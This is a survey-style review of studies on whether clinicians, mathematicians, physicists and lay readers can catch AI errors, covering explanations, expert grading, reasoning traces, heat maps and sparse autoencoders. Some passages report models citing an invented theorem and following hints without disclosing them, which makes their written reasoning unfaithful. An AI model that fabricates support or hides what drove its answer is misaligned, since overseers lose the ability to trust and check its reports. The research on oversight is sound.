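This experiment did not vary explanations, but Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did vary them in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They had 220 clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 options for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The AI's recommendations were simulated, and two-thirds of them were right.

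Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI, or with general prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. A placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without any recommendation.

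| Explanation | Score with right recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered scores overall, and right ones did not significantly raise them. Scores were lowest when wrong recommendations came with facts from the patient's history, and this was the only kind of explanation for which the drop from 0.357 was significant. But the score was not significantly lower than for wrong recommendations with no explanation (0.298), so the experiment doesn't establish that the facts made bad advice more harmful. It does show that listing the facts behind a recommendation failed to protect psychiatrists from its errors.

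When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored best with the prescribing rules, though this could also be chance. The rules might help by giving clinicians something to check a recommendation against, which a list of influential facts doesn't. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with a heart condition caused by high blood pressure. Guidelines advise against this, and a clinician could catch the error using a rule about which drugs to avoid in such patients. Clinicians were about equally confident whether the advice was right or wrong, so they could not have used their confidence to spot wrong advice.

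*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice a systematic fault in an AI model. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. They deliberately biased some of the AI models. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models could highlight parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to the disease.

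The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps may have recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the difference was not significant. These clinicians had room to lose accuracy and did, so the resistance of the primary care physicians in the skin study looks less like a general property of doctors.

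The heat maps could help only a clinician who noticed that the highlighted area was irrelevant and understood what that implied about the model. Each clinician also saw only a few biased predictions, far fewer than an auditor could compare.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations have helped professionals in several experiments, mostly by showing them where to look. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with physicians in internal and emergency medicine. All the AI advice was correct, and some X-rays had marks showing where the suggested condition was visible. Accuracy was higher with the marks, by 5.7 points among the other physicians (p = 0.04) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12).

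The results don't establish that only the less specialised physicians benefited, although the title suggests this. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The two gains differ by about 2 points, and the analysis covers just six X-rays. On the hardest of them, the marks seem to have helped radiologists considerably as well. The advice was never wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether the marks would also make physicians accept more errors.

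*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which professionals used an AI that made mistakes. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and half also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. The experiments measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on healthy or faultless cases and accuracy on diseased or defective ones.

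Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points for radiologists, from 79.1% to 83.8%, and by 7.7 points for factory workers. Both gains were statistically significant, and the tasks were close to the participants' real work. The AI alone scored 82.2% on the X-rays, which is higher than the radiologists scored without heat maps and slightly lower than they scored with them. No radiologists worked without AI, so it is unknown whether the AI, with or without heat maps, made them more accurate than they would have been alone.

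We can learn little about error detection from these gains. The AI's published accuracy implies that it missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions and raised three false alarms among the 43 without. It also made only five errors on the 200 circuit boards. Professionals could therefore have improved almost entirely by following more of its right answers. Each X-ray with a lesion counts for 7 points of balanced accuracy, so the radiologists' gain equals each of them finding, on average, about two-thirds of one more lesion or raising four fewer false alarms.

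A heat map is well suited to catching some of these errors. If the AI marks a spot on a circuit board as defective, an inspector with about ten seconds per photograph can look at that spot and see whether a component is missing, which is similar to checking whether a path crosses a wall. This should help her both confirm real defects and reject false alarms. When the AI overlooks a defect, its heat map probably highlights nothing useful, and she has to search the whole board as before.

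Explanations may help dermatologists in a similar way. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These accuracy figures average over right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether explanations helped dermatologists catch the AI's errors.

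An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses. But Xu and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their own finding that the kind of explanation did not significantly affect final accuracy.

### Which expertise mattered

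Skill at the particular task is the best-supported safeguard against wrong advice. Radiologists did better than other physicians when given wrong advice about X-rays, and in the skin study, people who knew more about skin disease were less likely to defer. General medical training was a weaker safeguard, since emergency physicians regularly look at chest X-rays and were still wrong in most cases where the advice was bad.

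Expertise seems to protect doctors from wrong advice mostly by letting them reach the right answer independently. A radiologist who spots a collapsed lung at the edge of an X-ray doesn't need to know anything about the AI to reject a diagnosis that misses it. This would explain why radiologists did better than other physicians when the advice was wrong, even though the quality of the advice made as much difference to them. If so, expertise will protect least on difficult cases, where specialists would often be wrong alone and may most want help.

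Years of practice are a poor substitute for measuring skill. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, more experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses, but experience did not predict who would follow bad advice. In the 2023 experiment, experience was not significantly linked to accuracy. A doctor can practise for 20 years and rarely see the disease in question, and unless she hears what happened to her patients, she may never learn which of her diagnoses were wrong.

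The evidence on whether knowing about AI helps is contradictory. In the 2023 X-ray experiment, where the advice was always right, physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate. Gaube and colleagues note that radiologists rated their own knowledge higher, which might explain the result. Among the clinicians choosing antidepressants, those who knew nothing about machine learning picked the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were also less accurate, more confident, and more likely to say the recommendations were useful.

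The 5% figure is about how often someone would pick the recommended drug by choosing at random from the 24 options, so some participants may have clicked through the questions without reading them. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and paid each a $20 gift card, and a fifth of them claimed extreme familiarity with machine learning. Another possibility is that knowing about AI made clinicians too sceptical, since two-thirds of the recommendations were right. Participants rated their own familiarity, and none of these experiments tested their method expertise.

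Expertise can also reduce accuracy when it makes people reluctant to accept good advice. In the skin study, physicians were right in 33% of cases, but they would have been right in about 79% if they had copied the AI every time. Resisting the AI could help them only in the fifth of cases where it was wrong. At the 11.5% accuracy they averaged alone, they would have diagnosed few of those cases correctly, adding only about 2 percentage points to their overall accuracy.

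Their caution looks more reasonable outside the experiment, because the researchers had selected photographs on which the AI did well. In ordinary testing, the same model had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main diseases. A physician needs to know how accurate the model is on patients like hers before deciding how much to defer to it, and she can't learn that from a heat map or rationale for one patient.

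## Studies in which experts grade a model's written reasoning

The doctors in those experiments had to choose a diagnosis or a treatment, so they could reject a wrong answer without finding fault with the AI's reasons. Other researchers have asked experts to grade the reasoning itself. These experts are better placed to find errors than most people who use AI, because they know to look for faults and usually have more time. If they miss errors or disagree, people using AI at work will probably do worse.

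### How experts mark an argument

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, had two fertility specialists grade a model's reasoning about 200 patients. The model, DeepSeek-R1, received each patient's record and the treatment plan that doctors had chosen, and wrote an argument leading from the record to the plan. It wrote three arguments per patient, each from a different prompt. One prompt contained only instructions, another added five randomly picked examples, and a third added six examples that physicians had selected for variety and written up carefully. Because the model was given the plan, all 600 arguments were post-hoc explanations, and the specialists could find bad reasoning even when the plan was good.

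The specialists used a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, to score each argument from 1 to 5 for its logic and clarity, its use of the important facts in the record, and its clinical accuracy. Before starting, they scored ten cases together and discussed their differences. They then worked separately, saw the arguments in random order, and did not know which prompt had produced each one. This blinding matters because a grader who expects one version to be better may well score it higher.

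Arguments written with the selected examples scored highest on all three criteria. They averaged 4.18 for clinical accuracy, compared with 3.91 with random examples and 3.85 with no examples.

One case shows the kind of error the specialists found. Both members of a couple carried a harmful gene variant, so their embryos needed genetic testing. The laboratory has to inject a single sperm into each egg for this test, because stray DNA could otherwise contaminate the result. Two of the three arguments correctly supported the test but also supported ordinary fertilisation, on the grounds that the man's semen was normal. That is usually a good reason, so a reader has to know how the test works to see the mistake.

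A score for a whole argument doesn't show where it fails. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban, in which experts had marked the specific errors. They point out that most research on supervising AI records only whether a judge rejected a flawed solution. If she rejected it for the wrong reason, we can be less confident that she will catch the next flawed solution. Marking each step avoids this problem. It is easiest in mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, and one dataset has 800,000 human labels for single steps of mathematical solutions.

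### Measuring agreement

One expert's marks may reflect personal taste, so researchers use several graders and measure how far they agree. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead, because two graders who approve of nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark, then

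κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two doctors sort 100 arguments into sound and flawed, and agree on 90. Each doctor calls five of the other 10 flawed.

| | Many flawed arguments | Few flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors say sound | 50 | 88 |
| Both doctors say flawed | 40 | 2 |
| Only one doctor says flawed | 10 | 10 |
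| Agreement (p₀) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 0.505 | 0.870 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the right-hand column, each doctor calls 93 arguments sound and 7 flawed, so pₑ is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.870.

The fertility specialists' scores clustered at 4 and 5, which lowers kappa in the same way. Liu and colleagues therefore treated kappa as secondary and emphasised how often the two scores were within one point of each other, which was 88% to 100% of the time. This standard is easy to meet, since two graders who each picked 4 or 5 at random would always be within one point of each other.

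The low kappa in the table reflects real disagreement, not just a statistical quirk. The two doctors flagged 12 arguments between them but only 2 in common. They agreed about most arguments but rarely about which ones were bad, which is what matters for catching errors. The difference between the prompts in the fertility study is more believable than the agreement figures, because random disagreement tends to cancel out over 200 patients. Both specialists worked at the same medical centre, though, so other fertility doctors might have marked differently.

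Graders can also agree much more on some kinds of problem than on others, which a single kappa doesn't show. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), three AI judges identified the method a model used in its reasoning. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a version that allows more than two graders. All three agreed on about 95% of the traces for two kinds of problem but only 43% for another, where the model sometimes gave a valid argument that was not the textbook one.

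### Mathematicians refereeing proofs

A research proof has to be right at every step, and often only a few specialists can tell whether it is. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, relied on informal discussion. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check.

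For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten problems. Two or three experts in the relevant field read each solution, which was labelled with an animal's name instead of the system's. Each referee read at most four solutions during the two-day meeting. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

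Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two grades. But the referees also found solutions that reached the right conclusion by an invalid argument. One problem asked whether an equation for a randomly disturbed system has at most one stable long-run distribution. The answer is yes, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete. But the proof cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Handling those exceptions was the problem's main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues write that this error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

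On another problem, the same model cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the result from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. The model had invented it, and it was practically identical to the statement the model was supposed to prove. All three referees noticed, but a less specialised reader might also have caught the error by checking the paper.

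A grader who compared only the conclusions would have passed both proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a language model to compare conclusions this way on problems from First Proof's third round, and rightly warns that the resulting grades are not reviews of the proofs.

The referees repeatedly complained that solutions explained routine steps in careful detail but the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with just an appeal to "standard arguments". Crowd workers in Park and colleagues' experiment also had more trouble with missing steps than with contradictions or invented details. Specialists have an advantage in noticing such gaps because they know which steps should be hard.

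A valid proof can come with a bad explanation. A referee called one solution's overview of its strategy "at best misleading", although the detailed argument below it was correct. Someone who read only the overview would have misunderstood why the result is true.

The referees often gave different grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned these solutions into a test for automatic graders. It left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. The referees must therefore have disagreed on at least 13, nearly half of the solutions from the other systems. Some disagreements were minor. For one solution, a referee chose "essentially flawless" and another asked for minor revisions because some sentences were hard to understand.

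For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so that complaints about style would not affect the correctness score. Wrong solutions could also receive negative scores. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this takes account of the work of reading a wrong proof.

Expert grading is becoming the main expense in these studies. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for a total of $36, and that a more elaborate system built largely on it solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts spent two days grading the answers from all five systems.

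### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Graders often save effort by comparing a model's answer with an expert's reference solution, but that solution can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several of them, but when the researchers went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

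The physicists recognised their errors only after the model's answers gave them a reason to check. If a physicist and the model had made the same mistake, nothing would have prompted a second look. Shared mistakes could happen more easily when physicists had used AI tools for their own solutions, as Chandra and colleagues say some did.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists review questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks and decide who or what was at fault.

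| Source of the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Question or reference answer | 194 |
| Grading of a correct answer | 95 |
| Model's answer | 19 |

Some of these faults could be spotted without an expert. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same value. Other faults were harder to see, such as a question about the energy of a magnetic system that didn't specify which of two common conventions it used. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

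The table somewhat overstates how good the models are. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right. They checked all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems written by specialists, and found that most were defective. They repaired 29 and discarded one.

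GPT-5.6-Sol's genuine errors included wrong answers that followed sound reasoning. One question asked for the sum of three quantities. In all four attempts, the model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. A careful reader could notice this mistake without being able to calculate the three quantities.

Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of 70 problems for one benchmark because they didn't have enough experts in the right subfields. In some areas, even experts may struggle to say what a correct argument must contain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Grading the Unspoken* (2026) that correctness in quantum field theory and string theory is partly tacit, and that comparing final answers doesn't show whether a model has reconstructed the intermediate steps correctly.

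### AI judges and expert judges

Since experts are scarce, researchers often use language models as graders. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same rubric that the fertility specialists had used. Its average scores for the three kinds of argument all fell between 3.96 and 4.00, so it missed the differences that the specialists had found. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better.

Newer judges can make the opposite mistake and report a large improvement where experts don't. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of 758 documents about machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, while the other took the model through a series of operations, such as uncovering hidden assumptions and looking for what was missing.

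Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher than the simple ones, and judges based on two other models also favoured them. But of four experts who did not know which analysis was which, two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

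The AI judges were most impressed by how the structured analyses brought out assumptions, which the experts who preferred the simple version found obvious. The paper's explanation is that AI judges reward an analysis for stating what was implicit, while experts want to learn something they didn't know. This is plausible, but four people can't establish what experts in general prefer, and there were probably only one or two experts in each of the three fields. The experts were also expressing preferences, so the split doesn't show which analyses had more errors.

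The AI judges' agreement is also weak evidence, because they may share a bias. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only which analysis was better, models from two families still chose the structured one 96.2% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar gap for fiction. AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for people. Three of the five AI judges ran on the same underlying model.

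A better rubric might help AI judges grade more like experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes interviewing experts about how they evaluate answers, turning their explanations into written standards, and refining those standards until different experts apply them consistently. It reports that experts from different backgrounds follow much the same sequence of steps but may disagree on difficult cases. An AI judge that followed such standards could grade many of the easy cases, but difficult ones would still need more than one expert.

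### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on anyone's judgment of the individual steps by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. The definitions, the statement and every step of the argument are then code, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. How a model found the proof and how persuasive it sounds don't affect the result, and someone who knows no number theory can run the check on a number theory proof.

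The most famous example dates from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Checking it took less than 48 hours, according to the news page AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

Lean verifies that the proof proves the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This requires reading the statement, the definitions it depends on, and the axioms the proof assumes. That is a tiny fraction of the work of refereeing the proof, because the statement is only that every zero of a certain function, apart from some known exceptions, has real part ½.

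Mistakes in such a translation can be easy to make and hard to notice. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula with subtraction may not mean what its author intended. A reader needs to know Lean as well as the mathematics to notice this.

Famous problems attract many people who will check the formal statement, but obscure ones may not. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Specialists in each field would have to check this, which should take them much less time than refereeing the proofs.

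People may also learn very little from a checked proof. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes machine-generated Lean proofs for 445 algebraic structures. The median length was 334 lines, which a person can read, but the longest was 333,557 lines, too long for anyone to realistically read. If a model adds an English explanation of why such a proof works, Lean doesn't check it, so the explanation could be as misleading as the overview that the First Proof referee complained about, even though the theorem is true.

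Few fields can use this method, because it requires a conclusion that follows from an exact statement by logic alone. Besides mathematics, it works in parts of computer science, such as proving that a program meets its specification. In physics, a checker can confirm that a result follows from certain equations but not that the equations describe a real material. In medicine, it could do even less. A program could check fertility plans against the rule that embryo testing requires sperm injection, and it would have caught the mistake about the couple with the gene variant. But a specialist would have to write that rule and decide when a patient is an exception.

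## Studies of people inspecting a model's internal computation

Expert graders judge a model's written argument, not how the model reached its answer. To study how models reach their answers, researchers have built tools that measure or change what happens inside a model, and a few have tested whether people can use these tools. Most of these studies test whether people understand the model, which is different from testing whether they catch its wrong answers.

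### Why a reasoning trace is not the computation

A language model writes its trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does a large amount of arithmetic on the text so far to choose each token, then adds the token to that text. The trace therefore affects what the model writes next, but it doesn't include any of this arithmetic.

Training doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning is valid when its answer is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the model that solved the exam problems, received rewards for correct answers in the right format, regardless of what its traces contained. An invalid argument that ended in the right answer received the same reward as a valid one.

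A common test of faithfulness is to put a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed such hints without mentioning them in their traces. In the paper's own, more detailed version of the test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged whether the writers of 100 personal accounts were in the wrong. It sided with the writer 37% of the time without a hint and 95% with one.

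To find out whether the reasoning mattered, Du and colleagues restarted the model many times from each step of a trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. If V is the chance of that answer before a step and Q the chance after it, the effect of the step is

A = Q − V.

Without the hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 15% with the hint. In most of the hinted cases, the answer was practically settled before the model wrote any reasons, so someone checking those reasons would have been checking text that had little effect on the answer.

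Influential steps in a model's reasoning can look just like the others. One solution to a geometry problem included two remarks about possible mistakes, first in the setup and later in the coordinates of a point. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, because the model then found a sign error.

Du and colleagues trained other language models to pick out the influential steps in mathematical solutions from the text alone. Fewer than 2% of steps were influential. Of the steps that these trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were influential when the final answer was wrong, compared with only 8% to 16% when it was right. This difference may be partly because the influential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The readers were AI models, but people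 would have had only the same text to go on.

A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If a model always multiplies 3 by 60 at a certain point, restarting it just before that step changes nothing, because it does the multiplication again. So these results don't show that most of a trace is unnecessary. Deleting steps is a different test. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and models did almost as well with half of the steps removed.

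Some evidence also favours traces. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to do the task. In their own experiments, solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained an influential step, while solutions to easier problems often had none. Traces are probably most informative on hard problems, where readers also have the most trouble checking them.

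Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with public full traces, many of them small. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't release the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests on the most capable systems.

### Inferring causes from a trace

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which step in a model's reasoning trace influenced a later one. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 solve 15 grade-school arithmetic problems, then deleted one sentence of a trace at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

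Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they saw a trace up to a target sentence and had to choose which one of four earlier sentences had caused it. They also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the causal sentence.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The standard error across participants is about one point, so they did slightly better than chance on these questions. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance. People score below chance when the wrong options look more important than the right one. Each model supplied only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

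Readers as a group got a little information from the traces. The most popular answer was right on 40% of the questions (the abstract says 42%), and random choices would do that well less than 2% of the time. Levy and colleagues call the result a universal failure because nobody got even half the questions right, but that description is a little too strong.

One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model began a different sentence. An earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is an obvious choice, but the model could repeat the length without that sentence because it was also in the original question.

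A participant who made the obvious choice had understood the arithmetic. The test measures influence on the next sentence, and a model can word its next sentence differently and still reach the same answer. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether people can check a solution, but good evidence that they can't work out how a model uses its trace just by reading it.

Background made little difference. People who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and others scored 30%. People familiar with reasoning traces scored 29%, and those who weren't scored 30%. Spending longer on a question didn't help either. These results don't test expertise in the method very well, because someone with that expertise would want to delete the sentences and rerun the model, as the researchers had done.

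### Heat maps and faulty models

A program makes a heat map from the model's scores rather than its written explanations. For the simplest kind, it calculates how much the score for the model's chosen label would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects as the image changes gradually from a baseline, such as a blank picture, into the real one.

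In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built faulty models to see which faults heat maps would reveal. For one test, they trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier could then sort animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. Its heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

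Other faults were much harder to see. Heat maps for mislabelled training pictures looked nearly the same as heat maps from a model trained with the right labels. Some methods produced nearly the same heat map after the researchers replaced the upper layers of a network with random numbers. A heat map made by such a method can't show what those layers have learned, and a user couldn't tell this from the picture.

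In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures with each model's predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They rejected models with mislabelled training data or random upper layers, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map, while a sound model got 4, 4 and 3. Most participants noticed that the highlighted area wasn't where they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

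*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some of the dog-breed classifiers relied on a spurious cue, something in the pictures that went with a label during training but had no real connection to it. The researchers warned only one of two groups that such cues might exist. The table gives median ratings on the same scale.

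| Shown with the predictions | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people who hadn't been warned to conclusively reject a faulty model. That conclusion is fair, but the paper's title makes the explanations sound less useful than they were. For these people, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point. Influential training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people warier of both models.

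A concept test measures how much a prediction depends on something the user names, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Only people who had been warned and saw the concept test rated the faulty model a 2. Such a test can work very well for confirming a suspicion, but only if someone already has one.

In tests without participants, heat maps usually highlighted a hospital tag in hand X-rays when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted the tag for a sound model too. When an X-ray had no tag, the heat maps gave little sign that the model relied on tags. They also didn't reliably reveal a model that relied on a blurred background.

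Because of these false alarms, the earlier idea of auditing a skin classifier with many heat maps works only if a sound classifier's heat maps highlight rulers much less often than a faulty one's. A more direct test is to add a ruler to photographs and see whether the diagnosis changes. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their own faulty models this way. They counted a model as faulty if adding a cue switched its answer to the label associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

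*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the cue in advance, and proposed a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. The score can show whether an explanation contains evidence of a fault, but not whether a person would notice that evidence. Noticing it was part of the difficulty in both experiments with participants.

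Professional training in machine learning may not be enough either. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools. One was SHAP, the feature-attribution method. The other builds models that add up a separate contribution from each input, so users can inspect each one. According to a student summary by Jude (2020), also titled *Interpreting Interpretability*, the data scientists tended to over-trust both tools. They build models for a living, so their mistakes suggest that method expertise has to include knowing the particular tool's limits.

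### Sparse autoencoders

In much recent work on language models, researchers try to identify the concepts inside a model instead of marking parts of its input. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one, which are the numbers it computes internally. Activations are hard to interpret individually because a model seems to store more concepts than it has activations, with each concept spread over many of them.

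Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, applied the method to a system that finds medical passages relevant to a question. The system first turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into scores for 3,072 features, keeps the 64 highest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those 64. In simplified form,

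z = TopK(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Vz + b,

where x is the original list, z the list of features, and x̂ the rebuilt version. Training adjusts the values in W, V, b and c to bring x̂ close to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one subject. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained the features so that a question and its relevant passages would have similar ones.

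At this stage, a feature is identified only by a number. To label it, the researchers collected the five passages and five questions that activated it most strongly, plus two passages that didn't activate it at all. A language model then wrote a label based on what the activating texts had in common, such as "bone" for feature 2177.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *DECODE* that a typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to label. Language models therefore write the labels and usually grade them too, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the labels and the grades. For example, if a feature responds to misspellings such as "freind" and "adress", its label may miss the shared spelling pattern. Two features may also divide mathematical terms between them arbitrarily. Checking these features one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because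 each looks fine by itself. Kim and colleagues built a system to help interpretability researchers find such failures.

Medical imaging has the same shortage of human checks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label 100 features from each of two image models. An AI judge picked the right label out of five for 83 features of one image model and 70 of the other, but the judge was a separate copy of the model that wrote the labels. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

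Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to read the labels of 30 features, each paired with a new passage, and rate how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and the three errors were all active features rated as unlikely to be active. Guessing would have got about 15 right, so the labels were clearly informative.

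The result is weaker evidence of how well people can understand the whole system. With 30 passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so the rate for ordinary features is probably lower. The task also left out borderline cases, because it compared inactive features with ones among the 20 strongest on a passage. Averaging five people's ratings removes some individual mistakes, so a single expert might do worse.

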